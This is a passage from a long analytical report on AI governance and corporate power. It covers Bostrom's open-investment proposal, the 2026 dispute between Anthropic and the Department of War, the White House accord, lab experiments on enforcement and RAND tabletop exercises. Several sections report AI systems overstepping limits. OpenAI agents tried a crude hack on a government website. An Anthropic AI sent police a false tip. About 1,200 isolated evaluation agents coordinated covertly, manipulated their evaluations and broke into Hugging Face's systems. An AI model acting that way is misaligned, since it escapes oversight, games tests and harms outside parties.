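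But the company would owe large sums only if it became enormous, and then it would have the most to gain from avoiding them. A payment of $247 billion is almost a hundred times what Amazon agreed to pay the Federal Trade Commission in 2025. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, the company would pay only if avoiding the payment cost more than that. It might be able to avoid paying legally, by reinvesting its earnings so that it reported little profit, earning them in an affiliate that never signed, or persuading the beneficiaries to accept less. Mohseni's model gives a similar reason to distrust a growing company's promises.

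OpenAI made a promise of this kind when it capped investors' returns. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. The 2025 restructuring replaced the cap with ordinary shares. The nonprofit's 26% stake may be worth more than its claim under the cap if OpenAI does moderately well, and it can receive additional shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. But in the extreme case for which OpenAI designed the cap, most of the money would now go to other shareholders. OpenAI renegotiated the promise, with the consent of two attorneys general, years before it could have cost investors much.

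Handing over shares early is a more reliable commitment than promising money later. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into its own Public Benefit Fund, according to Lichtenberg. They were worth about $75 billion at the November 20 closing price. If the fund can sell its shares, it doesn't have to rely on a much more powerful Anthropic to honour a pledge. If it keeps them, it will depend on the directors to pay dividends, and it can't use the shares to replace those directors because they carry no general vote.

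### Relying on property law

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more companies develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that people, funds and governments around the world be able to buy their shares. AGI is AI that is about as capable as people across most kinds of work. The host government would set safety rules and could stop a dangerous product, but it would promise not to seize the companies or impose punitive taxes on them.

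Bostrom expects existing property and corporate law to prove more reliable than an institution invented for AGI. Courts, investors and officials already understand shares, while a new international body would face its first serious test when the stakes were highest. Wide ownership would also give powerful people a personal reason to defend the system. Multinational companies do something similar when they invest in countries with unreliable courts and take on prominent local families as partners. Rival governments that owned shares might feel slightly less pressure to race or to sabotage the leading project.

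The model would spread ownership unevenly, but perhaps less unevenly than nationalisation would. Bostrom compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same share to 1 when one person has everything. He puts it at roughly 0.90 to 0.92 for stock ownership worldwide. If the United States nationalised AGI and gave every American an equal stake, it would be about 0.96, because 95.8% of the world's people would have none. The comparison is a weaker guide to control than to ownership, since Bostrom acknowledges that three asset managers hold about a quarter of the votes in large American companies.

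Anthropic's flotation shows how far a company's profits can be separated from control of it. Investors can now buy a share of the profits on the stock market, which moves the company towards Bostrom's model. But seven founders control the general vote, and four trustees were choosing most of the directors. Bostrom allows founders' shares with extra votes, although he would ideally spread both profits and votes widely.

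The proposal also relies on what Bostrom calls a "dual veto", under which the company and the government would each have to agree, whereas a nationalised project needs only the government's approval. This is an advantage over nationalisation as long as the two are fairly evenly matched. If the company outgrew the government, only the company's veto would still count.

A more basic problem is that the model protects the company from the state, when the danger may be that the state can no longer control the company. Bostrom counts it as a benefit that influential shareholders would oppose confiscation, but the same shareholders might also oppose a justified penalty or a break-up. Members of Parliament who owned East India Company shares had this conflict of interest.

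Critics also doubt that governments would keep their side of the bargain. A state that came to see AGI as vital to its security could nationalise the company whatever it had promised. Bostrom suggests placing some data centres abroad and giving several countries cryptographic keys to them. With nine countries, for example, the data centres might run only while at least four kept sending a signal, so any six could shut them down by stopping. Bostrom intends this as protection for investors, but it could also restrain the company. That restraint would work only while the company could not remove the shutdown mechanism or build data centres without one.

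Another objection is that the model could make the founders and early investors of AI companies extremely rich for taking risks with everyone's lives. Bostrom has replied that governments could still tax large fortunes more heavily, as long as the rates stayed well below 100%. Such taxes would partly address the unfairness but would do less to change incentives, because people who expect to keep even a fraction of an enormous fortune still have a strong reason to race for it.

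Property law also depends on the state, because shareholders need the same courts and police to enforce their rights that regulators need to enforce fines. A company that could ignore a regulator could ignore its shareholders too. Familiar law might last longer than a new treaty because more people depend on it and would notice a breach, but someone must still have the power to enforce it.

Bostrom intends the model mainly for the period before full superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If AI improves very quickly during that period, he expects ordinary regulation to fall behind, which would leave more to the judgement of whoever was then in charge, and he suggests putting government representatives inside the companies. After superintelligence, he thinks, governance may need fundamental changes, perhaps with advice from superintelligent AI. Whoever owned the companies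 by then would have a strong position in deciding those changes.

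## Governments and AI companies in 2026

The US government and the leading AI companies clashed several times in 2026, and each clash gives some evidence about who can compel whom. A check on a company can fail because the government lacks the power to enforce a rule, the information to know that someone has broken it, or the will to act. An election can replace officials who lack the will, but it can't make a company easier to coerce.

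| Event | Lever | Result by early December | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of War against Anthropic, from February | Ending government purchases and pressing other firms to cut ties | Anthropic lost the Department's business but kept its terms | Power, because a court blocked the broadest measures |
| OpenAI's disclosure about its agents, September 25 | Internal review and outside investigation | The public learned of the activity late | Information |
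| White House accord, September 29 | Public promises | Six companies signed, with no penalty for a breach | Will |
| Self-governance plans, October | Voluntary rules and gifts of shares | In progress | Will |
| Nonprofits' lawsuit, November 12 | Request for a court order | Pending | Too early to tell |
| Companies' calls for binding limits, November 30 | Appeals for legislation | No new law | Will |

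### What the Department of War and Anthropic wanted

The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic could not see how the Department used the model and had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use.

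In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers had not written existing law with AI surveillance in mind.

The Department argued that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how the military fights. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. One of his under secretaries said the company had suggested that officials call it in real time to ask for exceptions. The worry is reasonable in principle, since Elon Musk had already influenced a battle in Ukraine by withholding satellite coverage. But Anthropic offered to help the Department move to another supplier, which would have ended any veto.

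On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers who might let an adversary sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because one treated the company as a danger and the other treated it as indispensable.

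Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, with a six-month phase-out for the Department of War and some others. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work.

Agencies began to comply within hours. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, roughly ten or more times the value of the July agreement. Most of the pressure therefore came from the government's influence over other companies rather than its own purchases.

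### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth made two formal designations under separate laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, so the company had to bring two cases. It filed both on March 9. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the president's order, the boycott and one of the designations. That took 17 days, while the US search case against Google took almost five years to produce a remedy. A company that can show immediate harm may get a court to block government action much faster than a government can win a remedy against a company.

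Lin's final ruling, on August 27, went against the government on most claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, that it had denied the company a chance to respond beforehand, and that no law allowed Hegseth to order the boycott. The Department had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a war, but the undisputed evidence showed that the company could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Department had it. The day after the Department finalised the designation, an under secretary had told Anthropic that they were "very close" to a new contract.

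In April, however, the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation, which rested on a 2018 law about the security of government purchases. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with military supplies during an active conflict, according to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

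On September 25 the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Department in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The majority found "ample support" for the Department's view that Claude posed a security risk of the kind the law covers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

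Lack of information seems to have helped the government here. At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model was unpredictable, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. A supplier could also build hidden behaviour into a model before delivery, as the Department said it feared. But in Lin's case the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than other models of this kind. The Department would be just as unable to see inside a rival's model.

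In April, MeriTalk reported that the early rulings together shut Anthropic out of Defense Department contracts but left it free to work with other agencies. The later rulings had much the same effect. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged that the court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

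### Who compelled whom

The Department could exclude Anthropic but did not get Claude on its own terms, and Anthropic kept its limits but lost a customer. The Defense Production Act was the only tool under consideration that might have forced the company to supply the model, but Hegseth chose the designation instead. The dispute is therefore good evidence that the government can punish an AI company, but weak evidence that it can compel one to act.

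The government gave up fairly little by excluding Anthropic because the leading companies were so close in capability. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had "many other vendors to choose from", and OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon within hours of the break.

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at cybersecurity, and senior White House officials met the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to discuss working together. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Department of War, had begun using Mythos. This was an early and mild sign of the dependence on a single leading company that Ajeya Cotra describes.

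### How OpenAI's agents came to light

On September 25, the day of the appeals court's ruling, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways. The agents read public information on two Securities and Exchange Commission sites and data from the Census Bureau. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that OpenAI found no sign that the agents had used the Commission's passwords or accessed private data there. "Breach" is therefore too strong a word for what OpenAI itself confirmed.

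Transluce, a research laboratory that evaluates AI systems, found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried a crude hack on the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. The attempt failed, and the department found no effect on its systems. Transluce also found agents misusing sites of the Justice and Commerce departments and of five states, though it could not clearly trace all of this activity to OpenAI.

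OpenAI discovered part of the activity through an ongoing review of its models' behaviour. Transluce found new details in data on the open web and brought them to the company. The incidents happened without OpenAI's knowledge, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI systems go rogue and meddle with US state sites* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that disclosure had "not been as fast as we would have liked".

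The obstacle here was a lack of information. The public learned about agents on government websites from the company that ran them and from a nonprofit, Transluce, not from the agencies. If the agents had caused real damage, a victim might have been unable to prove whose they were, which a lawsuit for damages requires. The episode also shows the value of outside investigators who don't need a company's permission, since Transluce worked partly from data that anyone could have found.

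### The White House accord

Four days later, on September 29, President Trump signed a voluntary accord at the White House with the leaders of the largest AI companies: Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Elon Musk. The companies promised to set up "robust internal controls" and to work with an "independent external auditor" who would assess whether the controls worked. A board committee at each company would review the internal and external auditors' reports, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) also lists protections against AI systems gaining unintended access to other systems.

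Companies are to "partner" with an auditor, which appears to let them choose it, and the reports go to their own directors. An auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient, and a regulator might never see a bad report. Trump said that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", and that he would consult the industry before naming someone to oversee the accord.

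Trump called the accord "morally binding", and it has no legal sanctions. It still has some force, because every signatory had seen what the president did to Anthropic in February. But the threat of similar treatment depends on the president's mood, and a company could avoid it by staying on good terms with the White House, even if it did nothing to make its models safer.

According to the accord, it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law over time. When the accord was signed, Amodei said that how to deal with the risks was "still under discussion".

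Within about three weeks the administration had become firmer about security incidents. When Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide and had interacted improperly with government websites, the White House responded by declaring that AI companies must report such incidents and repair any harm. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes a warning from the president's Super Intelligence Force that "This notification and remediation process is not optional." A duty to report would help with the lack of information, provided that the company notices the incident, and OpenAI at first had not noticed its own.

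### The companies' own plans

By October, according to the same article, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's AI business were each working on a version of a system for regulating themselves, and potentially one another, outside formal government monitoring. Rivals are in some ways well placed to check one another, because they understand the technology and gain from exposing a competitor's failures, but they would have little reason to enforce a rule that hurt all of them.

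Some of the companies also made plans to share their wealth, which governments usually do through taxes. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund and earlier pledges by its founders and employees together set aside about 20% of the company for the public good. Musk promised every American child a share in SpaceX, costing about $10.5 billion in total. Altman suggested giving the US government 5% of OpenAI through a national investment fund, which would probably need Congress's approval.

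Altman's idea would give the public a claim on OpenAI's profits that would not depend on the company's future goodwill. It would also give the government a reason to treat OpenAI leniently.

VandeHei and Allen attribute the companies' freedom to Trump's lack of interest in new regulation. On that account, the companies are free because the federal government chose not to regulate them, not because they defeated a regulator.

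### Asking a court to stop development

On November 12, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The nonprofits are suing under California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

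Those warnings help outsiders, because the best evidence of danger is normally inside the company. But a chief executive who says that AI in general could be catastrophic has not admitted that any particular practice is unlawful. Courts are also more used to dealing with harm that has already happened. A judge who found for the nonprofits would still have to choose a remedy. The judge in the Google search case declined to order even the sale of a web browser, and halting the work of five of the world's most important AI developers would be a far bigger step.

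The case is still worth watching because, if a court ordered a halt, the companies' response would be much better evidence about power than anything from 2026 so far.

### Why would companies ask for limits?

On November 30, several AI leaders called for binding rules within hours of one another. Amodei proposed that Congress require risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators inside the companies. He also wanted companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and suggested that the government be able to block training or releases. Altman and Brockman argued for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and said companies should prove their safeguards before each new threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI leaders beg*, report these appeals and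 add that, eleven weeks after a similar essay by Amodei in September, there were "no new laws, no real enforcement".

The companies may be sincere. Each could fear both the technology and falling behind, and so accept a limit only if it also bound the others. Anthropic had recently pushed back its release schedule and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. That was a real sacrifice when the leading companies were only a few months apart. The proposed pause would also set back the leading companies most, because they gain the most from using AI to build AI.

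David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argues that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while small ones that build many custom models can't. If an audit cost $10 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of its revenue on it, and a start-up with $20 million would spend half. Safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially when anyone can download and alter them.

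Both readings can be true of the same proposal and the same person. Sacks's objection is stronger against audits required of every developer than against rules that apply only to the most powerful models. A company that mainly wanted to keep out competitors should resist exempting small developers. One that mainly feared the technology should accept the exemption, at least for weak models, and support penalties large enough to hurt it. Asking for regulation also carries little risk when the president is unlikely to agree. The companies' behaviour once Congress is considering a detailed bill will be better evidence of their motives than their essays.

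The companies publicly asked for rules, and the government did not adopt them. Whatever the companies' motive, these appeals don't fit Glaeser and Shleifer's account, in which firms pay to escape the rules.

### Unable or unwilling?

One way to tell whether a government can't act or chooses not to is to look at how it acts when it wants something. In February federal agencies cut off a leading AI company within hours, yet in September the same administration accepted a promise with no penalties. Binding safety rules were therefore missing in 2026 mostly because the government chose not to impose them.

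But ending a contract is easier than supervising a laboratory. Nothing that happened in 2026 shows that federal officials could find out what an unreleased model can do, or stop a company determined to train one. The government could probably stop the training by force or by cutting off the electricity if it knew where and when to act, but it may not have that information.

A government's willingness to regulate AI companies also partly depends on how powerful they are. Rugaber and colleagues note that investment in data centres has sped up growth and boosted the stock market, which has made richer Americans wealthier. A president may leave AI companies alone because he believes in free markets, or because he fears that regulating them would hurt the economy. In the second case, the companies are already becoming indispensable, and what looks like a choice may be the start of an inability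 to regulate them. One test is whether a later government that campaigned on strict regulation imposes it. If governments of every political outlook backed down once in office, it would matter little that each had chosen to do so.

### When the government gains too much

A government strong enough to control AI companies could also misuse them. The two uses that Anthropic refused, mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, could help a leader rule without broad support. Competition between closely matched companies makes the state less dependent on any one of them, but it gives little protection against misuse. If one company refuses, officials can turn to whichever rival objects least.

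Punishing one company can influence the rest. In Lin's case, 38 employees of major AI companies said that the measures against Anthropic threatened to discourage open debate about the technology's dangers. Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the September ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic lost that ruling, which concerns what the Department may keep out of its own supply chain and does not let the Secretary close a company. But a firm that earns much of its income from defence work may still find that power threatening.

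Amodei's proposal would give the government a stronger means of pressuring AI companies than any Hegseth used. Officials who could block a model's release could withhold approval until the company allowed the model to be used for surveillance or stopped criticizing the president. This risk doesn't make the proposal wrong, since a regulator that can't stop a dangerous model is of little use, but how the power is designed matters as much as how strong it is.

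One of the laws that Hegseth used already required him to consult officials, explain in writing why no milder measure would work, and notify Congress. The Department conceded procedural errors, and the record did not show which milder measures it had considered. These safeguards did not stop Hegseth from acting, but they gave Lin grounds to overturn his decision. With the country at war, the appeals court deferred much more to the government on the other law. A power to block AI models would often involve national security too, so Congress would need to spell out what officials must prove and how closely judges should check it.

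## Laboratory experiments on power and enforcement

Evidence from real companies and governments is hard to interpret because so much changes at once. In an experiment, researchers can give one player more power, keep everything else the same and see how conduct changes. The players are mostly students who earn less than $100, so an experiment can show the direction in which power changes people's conduct, but not how large the change would be for the head of a giant company.

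### A shared pot and someone to guard it

Many of these experiments use the public goods game. *Corruption, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Prosocial Institutions* (Muthukrishna, 2018) describes a simple version. Ten people each receive $10 and decide how much to pay into a shared pot. The experimenter triples the pot and divides it equally among all ten. If everyone pays in the full $10, each leaves with $30. But each dollar returns only 30 cents to the person who paid it, so someone who pays nothing while the other nine pay in full leaves with $37. In rich Western countries, players usually start by paying in about half their money, and contributions then fall towards zero.

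Contributions rise again if players can spend money to punish free riders. This works poorly in large groups, where people prefer to let someone else pay for it, and punished players sometimes take revenge. Groups do better when a tax on all players funds a single enforcer to punish free riders. The enforcer is a miniature regulator, and in the standard version of the game a stronger enforcer can sustain more cooperation.

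### When players can bribe the enforcer

In 2017 Muthukrishna and three colleagues published an experiment in which players could bribe the enforcer, called the leader. The 274 participants, all in Canada, played in groups of four to seven and received 10 points each round. They could keep their points, put them into the pot or offer them to the leader. The leader then chose, for each player, whether to punish, accept the offer or do nothing. The instructions used neutral language, and the computer picked a new leader at random each round so that nobody could build a reputation.

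Average contributions fell by 25% when bribery was possible. The researchers also varied the leader's strength. Each tax point spent on punishment took one point from the target if the leader was weak and three if the leader was strong. Strong leaders had about twice the odds of accepting a bribe that weak leaders had. Leaders kept all of a bribe but earned only 0.3 or 0.6 of a point from each point in the pot, depending on the version of the game. Strong leaders could also do more harm to players who didn't offer a bribe.

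This result seems to support Glaeser and Shleifer's argument that heavier penalties give people more reason to subvert enforcement. But in their model a firm buys its way out of a justified fine, while a leader in this game can also threaten an unjustified one. The experiment is therefore at least as relevant to the danger of giving officials strong new powers over AI companies as it is to the danger of companies corrupting officials.

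The researchers then tested two kinds of transparency. In the partial version, players saw how much the leader had contributed to the pot. In the full version, they also saw every contribution and bribe, without names, and how the leader responded to each. The table gives changes in contributions in standard deviations. One standard deviation was a little over 3 points out of 10.

| Return from the pot | Leader | Change when bribes are possible | Further change with partial transparency | Further change with full transparency |
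|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Weak | −0.21 | −0.10 | −0.01 |
| Low | Strong | −0.53 | −0.01 | +0.47 |
| High | Weak | −0.39 | +0.09 | +0.24 |
| High | Strong | −0.57 | +0.13 | +0.32 |

Under strong leaders, full transparency undid most of the damage when the return on the pot was low, and at least about half when it was high. Under weak leaders with a low return, full transparency had no effect and partial transparency made things slightly worse. Muthukrishna suggests that people who see everyone else paying bribes conclude that they would be foolish not to. In that case, people learn the going rate for a bribe from published information, rather than learning that bribery is wrong.

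A regulator facing a much stronger company would resemble the weak leader. If it published evidence of violations that it couldn't punish, other companies might learn that they could safely ignore it too. But a fall of about a third of a point is weak evidence for this, and transparency did help weak leaders when the pot paid well. Rotating the leader also removed the long relationship between regulator and firm that, according to capture theory, makes regulators easier to win over. Real bribery could therefore be harder to stop.

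### Leaders whom nobody can punish

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues removed enforcement by using a dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide money and the others have to accept it. Their first study randomly chose 162 of 478 students at a Swiss business school to be leaders. Each leader had one or three followers and made a single decision.

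In the version with one follower, the default gave the leader 220 points and the follower 190. The leader could instead give up 10 points to raise the follower's payment by 20, or take an extra 50 points and reduce the follower's payment by 60. Some leaders had a fourth option, which raised their own payment by 150 points and reduced their followers' payment by 180. Taking more for themselves therefore always reduced the group's total payment.

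| Followers | Options | Chance that the leader chose a harmful option |
|---|---|---|
| One | Three | 39% |
| One | Four | 59% |
| Three | Three | 61% |
| Three | Four | 78% |

Bendahan and colleagues conclude that power corrupts, but their design allows a narrower explanation. For a given gain to the leader, the followers' total loss was the same regardless of how many followers there were, so each of three followers lost only a third as much as a single follower would. Leaders may have found it easier to take 20 points from each of three people than 60 from one. The fourth option also tripled what a leader could gain, so leaders who had it had both more discretion and a bigger temptation.

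Both features are realistic, because a very large company can spread a harm thinly over millions of people and has more to gain from breaking a rule. The experiment suggests that these conditions would make harmful choices easier for its leaders.

A second study tested whether leaders would break a standard they had set themselves. All participants first said what a responsible leader should do. Only about 3% picked the harmful option, and the researchers told everyone this result. The 168 leaders in the final sample then made 15 decisions in three stages. Of these leaders, 72 gained two more followers in the second stage and the fourth option in the third.

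Among leaders who had not endorsed the harmful option, 81% of those who gained power chose it at least once in the last two stages, compared with 53% of those whose power stayed low. Leaders who scored high on a personality test of honesty behaved better at the start, but gaining power affected them just as much. A board therefore can't assume that choosing an honest chief executive will make up for weak checks later. Still, a fifth of the powerful leaders never broke their word, although nobody could have punished them for it. In the political models, everyone who has lost their leverage has to rely on this kind of restraint.

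Power had a larger effect on leaders with high testosterone. The University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism* describes a related experiment with 206 people, half of whom learned that they would be the "boss" of a group task and control its rewards. Both experiments assigned power at random, which let the researchers separate its effect from the character of those who seek it. In a real company both are present, so we can't learn much from either experiment about people who compete for years to lead one.

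### Unequal power to punish

Bendahan's followers were helpless, but in *Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma* (Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace, 2010), every player could punish the others. Groups of four played a public goods game, saw what each member had contributed and could then pay to reduce one another's earnings. The experiment compared two arrangements in which all four players could punish equally effectively with four in which one strong player did more damage per unit spent than each of the three weak ones.

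The result was hard to predict. A strong player might enforce cooperation alone, which would spare the others the cost of punishing and settle who should do it. But a strong player also had less to fear from punishment and might stop contributing, and the group would then depend on one person's willingness to enforce the norm.

Nikiforakis and colleagues found that groups with unequal power to punish cooperated as well as equal groups with the same average power. Strong players contributed about as much as weak players, punished more and earned more. The researchers had written in an earlier draft that strong players contributed less, so the result on individual contributions looks less secure than the result that unequal and equal groups cooperated similarly.

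The study is good evidence that inequality alone need not destroy cooperation. But three weak players could still safely gang up on the strong one. Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2016) point out in *Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment* that players never learned who had punished them, so nobody could retaliate. A company always knows which regulator has fined it. Cason and Mui's experiment, in which players resisted more often when the leader couldn't identify them, suggests that this difference matters.

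In Bone's own experiment, the weak player had no allies. In each of 50 rounds, two players chose how long to cooperate, up to five seconds. Each player earned one unit per second of cooperation, but whoever stopped first collected a bonus of six. Either player could then spend one unit to punish the other, who lost six units if the punisher was strong and one if weak. The 120 participants, students in London, each played one game with an equal partner and one with an unequal partner.

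Both strong and weak players cooperated more with strong partners than with weak ones. Yet players who had just been punished were no more likely to cooperate in the next round, whoever had punished them. Bone and colleagues conclude that punishment doesn't appear to increase cooperation in two-player games of this kind. People may adjust to what a partner could do to them, even if being punished does little to change their behavior. That would fit the theory of self-enforcing constraints, and it would suggest that a company is less likely to cooperate with a regulator whose fines barely affect it.

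Unequal stakes can weaken punishment too. In *Public Goods Provision and Sanctioning in Privileged Groups*, Reuben and Riedl compared ordinary groups with "privileged" groups, in which some members gained from contributing regardless of what others did. The privileged groups were worse at using punishment to raise everyone's contributions, and their members targeted the worst free riders less accurately. Inequality therefore has no single effect on enforcement, but it seems to do the least harm when the strong player still faces several others who can retaliate.

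### Language models in the roles of regulator and developer

Some researchers now use language models in place of human participants, which is cheaper and makes experiments easier to repeat. In *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025), four copies of the same model played a regulator, an AI developer, a user and a commentator representing journalists and other opinion leaders. The model was OpenAI's GPT-4o in some games and Mistral Large in others. Each game lasted one round, and the players could not communicate. The prompt listed what each player would earn under all 16 combinations of choices, and the model had to choose "Option A" or "Option B".

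The researchers varied the cost of investigating, the commentator's reward for a correct recommendation and the penalty for a wrong one. They also varied whether the commentator investigated the developer or the regulator.

| | Commentator investigates the developer | Commentator investigates the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Commentator | Investigates if the reward is high enough | Investigates if the reward is high enough |
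| Regulator | Does not regulate effectively, as game theory predicts | Mostly does not regulate effectively, contrary to game theory |
| Developer | Mostly builds safe AI | Departs from the theory's predictions |

The models' agreement with game theory is weak evidence of how an official would behave. In the sample prompt that Balabanova and colleagues print, the regulator earns more by not regulating, whatever the other three players do, so a model that can compare numbers should choose not to regulate. The researchers did not run the game with people, so we can't tell whether the models behaved as people would. The two models also differed, with GPT-4o's commentators investigating more often.

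The paper's mathematical model is more informative. In it, accurate reporting on developers can lead them to build safe AI even without effective regulation, but only if the cost of investigating is low enough. A company that kept its best AI systems secret would raise that cost, and could therefore weaken both the press and the regulator without bribing or threatening anyone.

In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) warns against assuming that AI agents will respond to institutions as people do. A person has one identity and a reputation to lose, while a developer can copy an agent, replace it or change how it behaves. He proposes putting matched populations of AI agents under different rules and comparing the results. Such experiments would be most useful for a future in which AI systems do much of the work inside companies and agencies, and would be weaker evidence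 about today's human officials.

### Players who can break the rules

In all the experiments with people, the experimenter enforced the rules of the game. A leader who took bribes could not abolish the shared pot, and a strong player could not stop the others from punishing. The experiments are therefore evidence about actors who are powerful within a set of rules. They are much weaker evidence about a company that could ignore a court or rewrite the law, because no player had that option.

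Törnberg describes a case in which AI agents broke the rules of a real test. In July 2026, OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity evaluations with about 1,200 agents that it meant to keep isolated. The agents found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and organised efforts to manipulate the evaluations. About 700 of them took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to learn more about how the evaluation worked. A researcher who recorded only the agents' scores on the assigned tasks would have missed this coordination, which was the most important result.

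Researchers could build a limited version of this into a public goods game, for example by letting the richest player buy the power to switch off punishment. They could then measure how rich that player becomes before buying it, and whether the others act in time to prevent it. The designer would still have to think of the move in advance, whereas officials in a role-playing exercise can invent their own.

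## Role-playing exercises with future AI crises

A tabletop exercise is a structured role-play in which participants respond to an invented crisis. They can improvise, and some have held the kind of job they are acting out. But runs differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell why one group decided differently from another.

### How an exercise runs

RAND, an American research organisation, runs a series of exercises called "Day After AGI" and publishes reports on them under the title *Infinite Potential*. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe the format in their report on a scenario named Robot Insurgency. Ten to sixteen people meet for two hours, with no preparation. In this scenario, they play the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, and a facilitator plays the national security advisor. Each player represents a department's interests but doesn't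 have to imitate any real official.

An expert briefs the group on a cyberattack against vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. The players question the expert, discuss options their fictional staff have prepared, and recommend a response. In the second turn, a week later in the story, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through networks worldwide and begun taking over factories. The players advise the president again and reconsider their first decisions. Some groups also work backwards from the crisis to identify what could have prevented it.

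Notetakers record the questions players couldn't answer, the capabilities they wished for and the plans they lacked. Analysts compare the notes from several runs and write an after-action report that mostly lists gaps in the government's preparation.

RAND's designers write both turns in advance, and no opponent reacts to what the players do, so an exercise of this kind can't show whether the players' plan would have worked. It can still reveal, for example, that officials don't know how to shut down a network.

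By about October 2025, RAND had run 52 exercises on nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours, according to RAND's Rich Girven. That works out to an average of 13 or 14 people per two-hour session. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now reports hundreds of simulations. Girven describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness".

### A company that asks for help

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of the Two Moonshots scenario. The scenario begins with intelligence that China plans to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within twelve months. A leading American AI company then claims to have already reached it and asks for direct government support.

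Players first had to judge whether the company's claim was true, and they wanted the government to be able to assess such claims quickly. They often favoured capital investment and looser energy rules to speed up AI companies' progress. They also identified ways to give the companies sensitive or even classified data.

Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Others worried more about the dangers of AI itself and were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

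The exercise was a two-hour game with no real procedure at stake, so it is weak evidence that real officials would bypass one. But it suggests that a check on a company could lapse without any pressure from the company, because officials who fear a foreign rival may treat their own government's procedures as an obstacle, including those that would have restrained the company.

A company that asks the government for help also gives it leverage, as the East India Company did with Parliament. A president could make support conditional on inspections, but this would be harder if his advisers believed that every week of negotiation helped China.

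### A government that needs the companies

In Robot Insurgency, players needed companies' help in three areas: shutting down machines, understanding the AI and finding out who was responsible.

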